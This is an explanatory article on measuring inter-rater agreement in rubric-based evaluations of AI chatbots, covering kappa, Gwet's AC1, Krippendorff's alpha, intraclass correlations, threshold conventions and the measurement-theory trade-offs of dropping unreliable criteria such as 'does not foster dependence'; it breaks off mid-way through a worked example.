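# Evaluating AI behaviour with criteria that raters cannot score reliably

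## What it means for raters to disagree about a criterion

In a rubric-based evaluation, people test an AI system by reading what it wrote and scoring it against written questions or standards. Researchers use this method when there is no answer key. For example, a program can check whether a chatbot multiplied two numbers correctly, but deciding whether it treated a distressed person well takes judgment. Each question or standard is a *criterion*. The *rubric* is the full set of criteria with their scales and scoring instructions, and a *rater* is a person who applies it. Because reading thousands of transcripts is slow and expensive, a language model, called a *model judge*, often does most of the scoring.

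Two qualified raters who have read the same instructions can score the same transcript differently. A criterion on which this happens often is *unreliable*. How evaluators should respond depends on why the raters differ and what the score is for.

A hypothetical rubric for a chatbot that supports lonely or distressed people has two criteria. The first, "gives a crisis number", requires the chatbot to supply the telephone number of a crisis line when a user mentions suicide. The second, "does not foster dependence", requires it not to encourage the user to lean on it in place of other people. A rater can score the first by looking for a telephone number, but scoring the second requires some idea of what dependence looks like in a chat, how much of it is too much, and whether a kind sentence from the chatbot adds to it. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), a real benchmark for emotional-support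 chatbots, includes both the provision of crisis resources and the fostering of dependency among its 19 metrics.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, explain why dependence on AI is hard to score. Overreliance on factual advice is fairly easy to identify, because it means accepting advice that was wrong. Emotional support has no equivalent test, because setting a threshold of intensity would require someone to decide how much comfort from a machine is too much. A supportive reply that may be appropriate once may also do harm when repeated for weeks to someone who is withdrawing from friends.

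Experts can disagree about how a criterion is defined, even before they use it to score anything. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), six specialists reviewed a rubric's definitions of chatbot behaviours. Four accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", while at least five accepted each of the others. That is a difference of only one vote on a small panel, though the definition with the least agreement was the one where one would expect disagreement.

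### From transcript to published result

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of how chatbots respond to users with suicidal thoughts. A language model plays the user, following one of 100 written personas. The recommended run has two conversations per persona, each up to 30 turns long. A model judge then reads each conversation and rates it on a five-part rubric, which includes whether the chatbot detects risk and whether it guides the user to human care. Ratings range from "best practice" to "high potential for harm", or a part can be marked "not relevant". To reach these ratings, the judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with the most serious harms. Once an answer reveals a harm, the judge sets the rating for that part and moves on to the next. The published results are a table for each chatbot showing the share of relevant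 conversations that received each rating.

Clinicians helped write the rubric, checked the personas, and used the rubric to score simulated conversations. Their scores then served as a test of the model judge. Belli and colleagues report agreement of 0.77 among the clinicians, and at least 0.77 between clinicians and judge, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The test matters because an earlier version of the judge made chatbots look far safer than clinicians thought they were. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), that version rated chatbot behaviour as best practice 88% of the time, while clinicians who read the same conversations did so 46% of the time.

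To check a judge in this way, evaluators need a *reference label*, a score they treat as correct. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the human validation study for VERA-MH, uses the consensus of clinicians. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses the majority vote of three physicians. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a study of mental-health chatbots, had two clinical raters, who agreed beforehand to use the more experienced rater's label wherever they differed. The researchers kept the other label as an alternate.

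Each of these procedures turns a split into a single value. Suppose five raters read one transcript from the support chatbot. All five agree that it gave the crisis number, but on dependence three pass it and two fail it. A majority vote records a pass on both criteria and doesn't show that the raters split on one. A model judge can then match the reference label on dependence while contradicting two of the five raters. The agreement behind reference labels can also vary widely between criteria. Physicians in the clinical-reasoning benchmark had an average Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.81, but on criteria about how a model applied evidence, the figures for individual physicians ranged from 0.48 to 0.69.

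### Reliability and validity

*Inter-rater reliability* is how far differences in scores reflect differences between the transcripts rather than between the raters. *Validity* is how well the scores support the conclusion drawn from them, which here is usually about how safe a system is. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong.

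The criterion "gives a crisis number" can go wrong in the same way as that thermometer. Chacón Sartori describes a chatbot that repeats one emergency number to a user who has declined to call it and is asking for any other option. Every rater would find the number in the transcript and award the point, but that score is poor evidence that the chatbot handles a crisis safely. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) also describes how researchers sorted television programmes by violence and worked hard to make their raters agree. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) explains more generally that raters can agree because they all misread the concept in the same way.

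Raters can also disagree widely about a criterion that is aimed at the right thing. Suppose twenty clinicians score versions of the support chatbot on dependence. Any two of them differ widely, yet the average of all twenty is worse for exactly those versions whose users later withdraw from their friends. The average is informative, although one clinician's score is close to useless. Following the Stanford chapter, one could object that reliability is necessary for validity, since a procedure that gives a new result each time cannot be measuring anything about the system. That is correct for the single score, and nobody should base a conclusion on it, but it does not show that the criterion is a bad one. Averaging helps only if the clinicians' differences are scatter around a common standard. If twelve of them hold one view of dependence and eight another, the average mostly reflects who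 was on the panel.

### Four sources of disagreement

Raters can differ because one was careless, because the criterion is vaguely worded, because the transcript lacks something they need to know, or because competent people hold different standards. These causes need very different remedies, but they can't be told apart from the scores alone.

A careless rater who is tired or skimming may miss a telephone number near the end of a long chat. Training and feedback help prevent such mistakes, and raters who keep making them can be removed from the panel. Adding raters also helps. As *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) points out, a majority vote corrects infrequent, independent mistakes, because raters will seldom make them on the same transcript.

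Managers are also too quick to blame disagreement on carelessness. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, when disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to a faulty task. One count suggests that carelessness can account for very little disagreement. In *Why Don’t You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), a linguist examined 2,574 tweets on which five crowd workers had disagreed about whether the text was offensive, and attributed the disagreement to sloppy work in 12 cases and to subjectivity in 1,699. Those figures need some discounting because the dataset came from a project that had already screened out poor raters, and a second linguist who classified 200 of the tweets agreed only moderately with the first about the causes. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds that the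 classification scheme infers personal bias from the topic of a tweet, without any information about the people who scored it.

Vague wording makes even attentive raters disagree. Suppose the chatbot writes, "I'm here whenever you need me." One rater counts any invitation to come back as fostering dependence, and another counts only remarks that run down the user's friends or family. The instructions don't cover this case, so both raters are following them. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives a simpler example. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", a rater may label Berlin a place or an organisation unless there is a rule. This kind of disagreement calls for rewriting the criterion to specify which sentences count. The transcripts to check are those on which raters split, because a criterion can be clear for most transcripts and fail on a few that its author didn't anticipate.

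Wording also affects model judges' scores. Chacón Sartori had one judge score 57 conversations on a ten-point scale, then again with each metric broken into five pass-or-fail checks. The average score fell by at least a point on 10 of the 19 metrics, largely those that left the most to interpretation.

Rewording a criterion doesn't help when raters lack the information they need to apply it. Suppose a user tells the chatbot, "You're the only one I talk to," and the chatbot answers warmly. Whether it is easing the user's isolation or deepening it depends on the preceding weeks, but raters have only one evening's transcript, so they guess. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey of work on toxic comments, describes raters who imagine different contexts for the same text, and cites research in which judgments of most comments changed once raters saw the background. VERA-MH treats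 every conversation independently by design, which suits its subject but would hide dependence that builds up between sessions. Evaluators can show raters more of the history, or let them mark a transcript as impossible to score.

The remaining disagreements are between raters who have read carefully, understood the wording and seen everything relevant. One clinician holds that an isolated person in crisis needs warmth tonight and that dependence can be addressed later. Her colleague holds that every reply should point towards other people. Their disagreement is *systematic*, meaning that it follows a stable pattern, and more training in the rubric will not remove it unless the training amounts to telling one of them to give way. The raters for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, reviewed their own disagreements. After errors were corrected and compatible answers pooled, most of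 the disagreements that were left came from differing interpretations that each side recognised as valid.

The sources disagree about the remedy. Harvey and colleagues recommend clearer instructions here, as they do for vague wording. Kraus and Kroll argue that some concepts lose their meaning when defined exhaustively, and that evaluators should preserve the spread of answers as information. Both can be right, for different purposes. A written rule can settle which standard an evaluation applies, but somebody has then chosen between two defensible views of good care and ought to take responsibility for that choice. Where nobody has the authority to choose, the finding is that raters disagree about the standard.

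Evaluators can partly tell these causes apart by asking raters to score the same transcripts again some weeks later. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes comparing raters with their own earlier scores as well as with one another. A rater with a firm standard will give the same scores again, while a careless one will not. But a rater may also be consistent because she has settled on one reading of a vague sentence, and then only rewriting the sentence shows whether the disagreement goes away. Letting raters mark a transcript as unscorable reveals missing context. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational-linguistics papers reported how well raters agreed with themselves.

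### The dilemma

Suppose the raters of the support chatbot agree almost perfectly about the crisis number and hardly at all about dependence. There is a serious case for removing the dependence criterion. If a different pair of raters would have reversed the result, publishing it misleads whoever relies on it, and a developer may be blamed or credited for a result that depended on which raters were chosen. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, show how much results can depend on who does the scoring. They reanalysed the scores that 15 trained raters had given to article summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. After a statistical correction for harsh and lenient raters, two models that had trailed the leader in the raw averages ranked highest, ahead of the human-written summaries.

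The case for keeping a criterion that raters disagree about depends on *coverage*, which is how much of the behaviour that matters the scored criteria represent. Suppose a chatbot gives the crisis number at once, then tells the user that her friends would never understand her as it does. If the rubric scores only whether the chatbot gives the number, it earns full marks. The published table will probably still use the word "safety", and readers cannot tell from it that anyone considered the user's dependence on the chatbot.

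The behaviour is also common enough to matter. Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversations donated by users of two companion apps, and found signs of emotional overreliance in 63.2% of them and visible harm in 10.5%. Because these users chose to donate their chats, the rates may not hold for users in general. The study also offers some hope for measurement, because it replaced the broad notion of overreliance with 14 observable behaviours, and language models matched human labels satisfactorily on 12 of them in at least one set-up. But these are behaviours of the user, and the dependence criterion requires raters to judge whether the chatbot encouraged them.

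Evaluators cannot base conclusions on unreliable scores, but if they drop a criterion because qualified raters score it inconsistently, they may miss failures in behaviour that matters for safety. This raises the questions of what they should do with such a criterion, and how they should measure and report agreement between raters so that readers can tell which scores are reliable enough to support conclusions.

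## How agreement between raters is calculated and where the figures mislead

The simplest measure of agreement is *percent agreement*, the share of transcripts to which two raters give the same score. Raters will agree some of the time even if they ignore the transcripts. Suppose two clinicians each pass 90% of the support chatbot's conversations, choosing them at random. Both will pass about 81% of the conversations and both will fail about 1%, so they will agree on about 82% without reading any of them.

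Most other agreement statistics subtract the agreement that chance would produce. They define chance differently, and the choice of definition can move a result from near 0 to near 1 on the same data. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a comparison in which 20 statistics gave significantly different results on the same datasets. *Assumptions behind intercoder reliability indices* identifies 24 assumptions behind such statistics. The literature had left most of these assumptions unexamined.

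### Coefficients for categories

Jacob Cohen introduced *Cohen's kappa* in 1960 for two raters who sort the same items into unordered categories, such as pass and fail. Its formula is

kappa = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is percent agreement written as a fraction, and e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same pass rate but assigned passes at random. If the raters pass shares p₁ and p₂ of the transcripts, then e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The numerator of kappa is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. For the two clinicians who passed 90% at random, a and e are both 0.82, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means the raters agreed less often than expected by chance.

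Kappa treats all disagreements equally, so on a five-point scale a 1 against a 2 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. *Weighted kappa* weights each disagreement by its distance on the scale, often the squared distance. *Fleiss' kappa* extends the method to more than two raters by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If five raters split three to two over whether the chatbot fosters dependence, four of the ten possible pairs agree, and the transcript contributes 0.4 to a. A unanimous transcript contributes 1. The value of e is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all scores.

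With only two raters, Fleiss' kappa reduces to an older coefficient called Scott's pi, which differs from Cohen's kappa when one rater fails more transcripts than the other. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 transcripts. If each fails 50, kappa and pi are both 0.20. If one fails 70 and the other fails 30, pi stays at 0.20 but kappa rises to 0.31. Kappa can therefore be higher when two raters disagree about how common a problem is. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes this paradox and the one in its title, which arises when nearly all items fall into one category.

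*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the average disagreement between scores for the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between scores paired at random from the whole dataset. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores, the usual choice is the squared difference. With two raters, plain categories and no missing scores, alpha is almost identical to Scott's pi.

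Alpha is attractive mainly because it accepts any number of raters and still works when some raters have skipped transcripts. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed it as the standard measure for their field, and the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter calls it the default for messy evaluation data from many raters.

The statistician Kilem Gwet disagrees with all of these coefficients about what chance agreement is. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, objects that kappa treats every score as though it could have been a guess. In his model, raters guess only when they cannot decide, and they score everything else correctly. His coefficient, *AC1*, keeps the form of kappa and replaces the chance term:

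AC1 = (a − g) / (1 − g), with g = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the average share of items that the two raters put in one of the two categories. Gwet assumes that a guess is a fair coin toss, so raters agree on half of the items where guessing occurs. He cannot observe how often they guess, so he estimates it from how evenly they use the categories, as 4p(1 − p). The estimate is 1 when they use both categories equally and close to 0 when nearly all their scores are the same, and g is half of it. AC1 also extends to more raters and categories, and AC2 is the related coefficient for ordered scales.

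### When the harm is rare

Suppose two raters read 1,000 transcripts and look for replies that encourage self-harm. Each flags 20, and 10 of those are flagged by both. They disagree about 20 transcripts and agree about the other 980, or 98%. Kappa's chance term is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. AC1's chance term is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392, which gives an AC1 of 0.98.

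Another measure, *positive agreement*, leaves out the transcripts that neither rater flagged. It is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both raters. Here it is 20 / 40, or 50%.

Percent agreement and kappa are closer when the harm is common. Suppose each rater flags 500 of the 1,000 transcripts, and 490 of those are the same. They again disagree on 20 transcripts and agree on 98%, but the agreement expected by chance is now 0.5, so kappa is 0.96.

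| Flags by each rater | Shared flags | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 98% | 0.49 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 20 | 0 | 96% | −0.02 | 0.96 | 0% |
| 500 | 490 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 98% |

Gwet regards the fall in kappa as a fault in the statistic. In his example, two raters put 118 of 125 people in the positive category and disagreed about the other seven. They agreed on 94.4% of cases, yet Scott's pi was −0.03 and kappa was about −0.02, while AC1 was 0.94. He argues that it makes no sense to attribute almost all of that agreement to chance when the scores show so little sign of guessing. Xie (2013) also argues for AC1 over kappa for unordered categories. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, adds the practical concern that clinicians lose confidence in a measure with poor reliability figures. Four pairs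 of clinicians in that study agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. The pair with the lowest kappa, 0.565, had an AC1 of 0.757.

One rater scored two of Gwet's 125 cases as negative and the other scored five, but they never chose the same case. If "negative" meant "encouraged self-harm", the raters would not have agreed on a single instance of harm, and AC1 would still be 0.94.

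Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain that g, the quantity Gwet calls chance agreement, equals the probability that two independent raters with the same pass rate would disagree. As scores become more lopsided, accidental agreement becomes more likely, but g gets smaller, so AC1 subtracts less for chance. In their example, two raters each give a positive score to 90% of items and disagree on 20% of items, the most those rates allow. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Artstein argues for the kappa family using a real task in which only about 200 of the more than 19,000 words in a text belonged to passages that rename a gene. Two annotators could mark entirely different sets of 200 words and still agree on 98% of the text.

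Gwet also ran a simulation in which he knew the true reliability. With 95% of the items in one category, kappa was between 32% and 60% too low on average, and AC1 was never more than about 2% too low. Vach and Gerke reply that this is unsurprising, because Gwet defined the true value with the same model of guessing from which he derived AC1. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (2024) adopts Gwet's model of occasional guessing but shows that AC1 is a biased estimate of the reliability the model implies. That implied reliability depends only on percent agreement. In the last row of the table, for example, it is 0.98, but AC1 is 0.96.

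That bias is small, and the more serious problem is how the model defines reliability. Suppose that 960 of the 1,000 transcripts are plainly harmless and that the two raters toss coins over the remaining 40. On average they will both flag 10, both clear 10 and split on 20, which gives the figures in the first row of the table. Under Gwet's model, the reliability of these scores is 0.98 because the raters guessed on only 4% of the transcripts, even though every flag came from a coin toss. AC1 correctly reflects how seldom these raters were in doubt, but it doesn't measure whether they can recognise the harm.

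Gwet's complaint is still partly justified, because kappa depends on how common harm is as well as on the raters. If two raters are each right 95% of the time, on harmful and harmless transcripts alike, and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 90.5% of transcripts however common harm is. But by a formula that Gwet derives, their kappa is 0.81 if half the transcripts are harmful, 0.61 if a tenth are, and 0.25 if 2% are. The raters are equally skilled in all three cases, so an evaluator would be wrong to read the 0.25 as a sign of poor training.

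Their flags, however, are much less reliable when harm is rare. With 20 harmful transcripts among 1,000, each of these raters would flag 19 harmful ones and 49 harmless ones, so most of the flags would be false. The low kappa is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that the raters are inaccurate. Vach and Gerke similarly argue that any reasonable measure has to depend on prevalence as well as on the rate of agreement.

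For a safety criterion, evaluators usually want to know whether another rater would have found the same harms. Positive agreement measures this most directly, and kappa comes closer than AC1. In a companion paper, Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting agreement on positive and negative cases separately. Positive agreement is not corrected for chance, but this matters little when harm is rare. Two raters flagging transcripts at random would have a positive agreement of about 2% if each flagged 2% of them, but about 90% if each flagged 90%, which would make the figure useless.

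Both kappa and positive agreement depend heavily on a handful of transcripts when harm is rare. In the first row of the table, two more shared flags would raise kappa to 0.59, and two fewer would lower it to 0.39. In Gwet's simulation, kappa's standard deviation across samples of 100 items was about 0.16, compared with less than 0.03 for AC1. A pilot study with only five harmful replies cannot establish whether raters agree about harm, whichever coefficient it uses.

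### Graded scores and the strict rater

When raters give numerical scores, researchers often use an *intraclass correlation*, or ICC. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items. Let I be the variance between items, R the variance that arises because some raters are stricter than others, and E whatever variance is left over. Three versions are common:

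ICC(2,1) = I / (I + R + E)

ICC(2,k) = I / (I + (R + E) / k)

ICC(3,1) = I / (I + E)

ICC(2,1) is the reliability of a single score from a rater drawn at random from a larger pool, so differences in strictness between raters lower it. ICC(2,k) is the reliability of the average of k such raters' scores. ICC(3,1) is for a fixed set of raters who all score everything, and in its usual form it ignores constant differences in strictness.

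Suppose a lenient rater gives four chatbot replies 4, 4, 5 and 4, and a strict rater gives the same replies 2, 2, 3 and 2. The strict rater is always two points lower, so the ordinary correlation between their scores is 1. The average scores for the replies are 3, 3, 4 and 3, which have a variance of 0.25. The two raters' own averages are 4.25 and 2.25, which have a variance of 2. The leftover variance, E, is 0. ICC(3,1) is 0.25 / 0.25, or 1, and ICC(2,1) is 0.25 / 2.25, or 0.11. Averaging the two raters' scores raises the ICC(2,1) figure only to 0.20.

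Alpha gives the most alarming result. The paper on *krippendorffsalpha*, a software package for calculating it, bases alpha for numerical scores on squared differences. The two scores for each reply differ by 2, so the observed disagreement is 4. The eight scores form 28 pairs, with an average squared difference of 2.71. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4 / 2.71, or about −0.47.

Alpha can be negative even when raters rank the replies in the same order, as these two did. It is negative here because two scores for the same reply always come from different raters, while some of the pairs drawn at random come from the same rater and are therefore close together. An evaluator who sees a negative alpha should compare the raters' average scores before concluding that they have opposite ideas about the criterion.

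Whether the strictness matters depends on how the evaluator will use the scores. As the Stanford chapter explains, a judge who uses one end of the scale makes the level of a score less dependable but leaves the ranking intact. If both raters score every reply from every chatbot, their difference affects all the chatbots equally and ICC(3,1) is appropriate. But if a score of 3 counts as safe enough, the lenient rater passes all four replies and the strict rater passes one. Strictness also matters if different people score different chatbots, since a chatbot could then do badly only because it was assigned the strict rater. ICC(2,1) is the relevant figure in both of these cases.

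ICC(2,k) can be high even when individual raters give very different scores. In *BenGER*, a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers independently graded each of 45 solutions on a 100-point scale. ICC(2,k) was 0.84, yet the highest and lowest grades for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average. The pass mark was 50, so a gap of that size could easily decide whether a solution passed. If k was three, 0.84 corresponds to about 0.64 for a single reviewer. The higher figure is appropriate if the evaluation uses the average of three reviewers, but it is misleading if only one person scores each transcript in the main study.

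An ICC also depends on how varied the items are, much as kappa depends on prevalence. If a chatbot handles every conversation about equally well, the variance between conversations is close to 0 and so is the ICC, even if the raters never differ by more than a point. A low ICC can therefore mean that the raters are inconsistent or that the conversations barely differ in quality.

| Coefficient | Data it suits | Main caution |
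|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories, two raters | Includes agreement by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories, two raters | Falls when one category is rare |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories, two raters | Depends on the chosen penalties |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered categories, more than two raters | Falls when one category is rare |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any scale, any number of raters, missing scores | Can be negative when one rater is merely stricter |
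| AC1 | Unordered categories, two or more raters | Can be high when raters share no flags |
| ICC(2,1) | Numerical scores from one rater out of a pool | Low when the items are alike |
| ICC(2,k) | The average score of k raters | Can hide wide gaps between individuals |
| ICC(3,1) | Numerical scores from a fixed set of raters | Ignores differences in strictness |

### Pooling several criteria

A rubric with ten criteria produces ten agreement coefficients, one for each criterion. Pooling all the scores to calculate a single coefficient can make agreement look much better than it is on any of the criteria.

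Suppose two raters score 100 transcripts from the support chatbot on two criteria but ignore what they read. They know that the chatbot nearly always gives a crisis number, so each independently passes a random 90% of transcripts on that criterion. They have also heard that it tends to foster dependence, so each passes a random 10% on the dependence criterion. On each criterion they agree 82% of the time and kappa is 0. If an analyst pools all 200 pairs of scores, the raters still agree on 82%. But each rater has passed half of the pooled items, so the agreement expected by chance falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.64. The higher kappa reflects only the raters' shared expectation about which criterion the chatbot usually passes.

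Pooling has this effect because it leaves the average observed disagreement unchanged but increases chance disagreement, the amount expected by chance. Chance disagreement is greatest when passes and failures are equally common, and a mixture of easy and hard criteria is closer to that balance than the criteria are separately. For Scott's pi, the pooled coefficient is never lower than the average of the separate coefficients, weighted by each criterion's chance disagreement, and the two are equal only when every criterion has the same pass rate. An intraclass correlation rises in a similar way if one criterion usually gets fives and another usually gets twos, because the gap between the criteria counts as a real difference between items.

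Figures in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) show the same effect in a different statistic. The team trained a network to predict whether a reply would satisfy a criterion, and in one test it could use only the prompt and the criterion's wording. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen failure. Within a single criterion, the network scored 50%, the same as chance, because it had no information about the reply. When results were pooled across criteria, it scored 74.1%. The full method, which also used the reply's results on other criteria, scored 79.5% when pooled but only 65.8% within criteria. Most of the apparent success in the pooled figures came from predicting which criteria were easy to satisfy.

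Calculating a coefficient for each criterion and then averaging them avoids this inflation, but the average can still hide criteria on which raters agree poorly, such as those about evidence in the clinical-reasoning benchmark described earlier.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers commonly compare an agreement coefficient with a threshold of 0.40, 0.67, 0.70 or 0.80. None of these thresholds comes from a calculation of how much disagreement is acceptable in an AI evaluation.

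The threshold of 0.40 is a boundary in a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977 for interpreting kappa. They called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that they acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. Douglas Altman later kept the boundaries but changed some of the names, such as "substantial" to "good". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints both scales and warns that they are only a guide and don't help much with the clinical meaning of an assessment.

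The thresholds of 0.67 and 0.80 come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts. In his textbook, Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on variables with a reliability of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. Computational linguists then adopted the higher figure. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) questioned whether that threshold suited computational linguistics, because content analysts in the 1970s wanted to correlate two variables, while computational linguists today use hand-coded data in a completely different way. The same doubt applies to AI evaluation, because the reliability a score needs depends on whether it is used to rank two chatbots, support a decision to release one of them, or serve as the reference label for a model judge.

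People usually trace the 0.70 threshold to Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory* (1978). Nunnally was writing about the reliability of test scores, which researchers often estimate from how consistently people answer the questions in a test. He considered 0.70 sufficient for early research, but wanted at least 0.90 for important decisions about individuals. People now use 0.70 as a general standard, often without mentioning that he meant it for early research.

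A threshold set for one coefficient also loses its meaning when an analyst applies it to another. The 2013 study of personality disorders applied Landis and Koch's labels to both of its coefficients, so the same pair of clinicians had "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. Vach and Gerke reject this practice because AC1 is usually higher than kappa on the same data. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) also warns that the two coefficients' values are not comparable. In the self-harm example, the labels would be "moderate" for kappa and "almost perfect" for AC1.

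These choices can decide which criteria remain in a rubric. With the earlier pair of raters, who are right 95% of the time, an evaluator who removes every criterion with a kappa below 0.70 will keep one on which half the transcripts are harmful and remove one on which a tenth or fewer are, although the raters judge both equally well. Applying the same threshold to AC1 will keep both criteria, but it will also keep a criterion on which two raters never flag the same transcript.

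## What measurement theory predicts when an unreliable criterion is dropped

Removing criteria that fall below a reliability cut-off usually makes the remaining scores more reliable, but it does not always make them better evidence about safety. Psychologists and educational testers have studied this problem since at least the 1940s. According to their theory, the result depends mainly on how closely the dropped behaviour is related to those that stay in the rubric.

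### Attenuation

In classical test theory, the standard statistical account of test scores, each score is the sum of a *true score* and a random error. The true score is the average score a chatbot would receive from an endless supply of similar raters. *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?* (Linacre, 1996) defines reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, which is the same kind of ratio as an intraclass correlation.

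Random error widens the spread of the scores but adds nothing to their relationship with any other quantity, so it weakens every correlation that involves them. This weakening is called *attenuation*. If the other quantity contains no error of its own,

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Suppose chatbots' tendency to foster dependence has a true correlation of 0.6 with how much their users later withdraw from friends. If raters score dependence with a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation will be only 0.33, and an evaluator may conclude that dependence matters little. Because no true correlation exceeds 1, the scores' correlation with any other variable cannot exceed √0.3, or 0.55. At a reliability of 0.9, the limit is 0.95.

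Unreliable scores also rank chatbots poorly. If true scores and errors are normally distributed, a score with a reliability of 0.9 puts two randomly chosen chatbots in the right order about 90% of the time. At a reliability of 0.3, this falls to 68%, where chance would give 50%. This is the statistical case for dropping the dependence criterion, because adding its score to a total also adds its error.

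However, 0.95 is only an upper limit. A crisis-number score with a reliability of 0.9 could correlate with safe behaviour at 0.95 or not at all, because a "true score" in this theory is a consistent score and need not be accurate, as Ennis (1999) points out in *Test Reliability*.

### What a consistent rubric can leave out

Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two ways scores can fail to support the conclusions people draw from them. *Construct underrepresentation* means that an assessment omits important parts of what it is supposed to measure, as when a reading test covers only vocabulary. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something unrelated to the target affects the scores. For example, a mathematics test with long, wordy questions can accidentally measure reading.

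Dropping the dependence criterion risks the first of these failures. Messick worried mostly about people who score too low because a test gives them no chance to show what they can do. In a safety evaluation, the greater danger is that a chatbot scores too high because the rubric leaves out a criterion it would have failed.

Messick also holds that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. An evaluator who drops the dependence criterion and reports the remaining scores as "crisis response" may therefore have a valid result. The evaluator no longer claims to measure dependence, but dependence still hasn't been assessed.

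A second result from test theory is that, beyond some point, making a test more reliable can make it less valid. Jane Loevinger named this the *attenuation paradox* in 1954. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) gives an earlier argument by the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker. If all the questions on a test are equally hard and perfectly reliable, anyone who passes one will pass them all, so the only possible scores are full marks and zero. A 40-question test would then sort people into the same two groups as a single question.

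Linacre simulated 1,000 groups of 114 people answering 40 pass-or-fail questions, with a different spread of ability in each group. As the spread increased, reliability and validity (the correlation between scores and actual ability) at first both rose. Once the spread was very wide, reliability kept rising but validity fell, because the test compressed a wide range of abilities into a narrow range of scores.

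The attenuation paradox is probably uncommon in practice. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, Lord (1954) found that it arose in a smaller range of cases when he used a more suitable measure of correlation, and complained that people greatly exaggerated how often it occurs in real tests. According to Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Tucker himself thought it safer for reliabilities to be too high than too low.

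The paradox also concerns agreement between questions, whereas inter-rater reliability concerns agreement between people. Two raters could agree perfectly on ten criteria that cover ten unrelated behaviours. The paradox applies most directly when evaluators choose criteria because their scores correlate. Ennis describes test makers who removed questions that correlated poorly with the rest to raise a test's internal consistency, which is how closely its questions correlate with one another. He argues that this reduces a many-sided ability such as critical thinking to one of its sides.

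Selecting criteria by rater agreement can also narrow a rubric, if the remaining criteria all concern what is easiest to see. Raters might end up scoring whether the chatbot gave a crisis number, whether the number was correct and whether it came early in the conversation. They would agree on all three, but the second and third criteria would add little to what the first covers.

### A worked example with two behaviours

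Suppose the support chatbot's safety is the equally weighted sum of two behaviours, handling crises well and avoiding dependence, which are unrelated across the chatbots in an evaluation. Raters score crisis handling with a reliability of 0.9 and dependence with a reliability of 0.3, and their errors are random. The evaluator standardises both scores to a variance of 1 and adds them.

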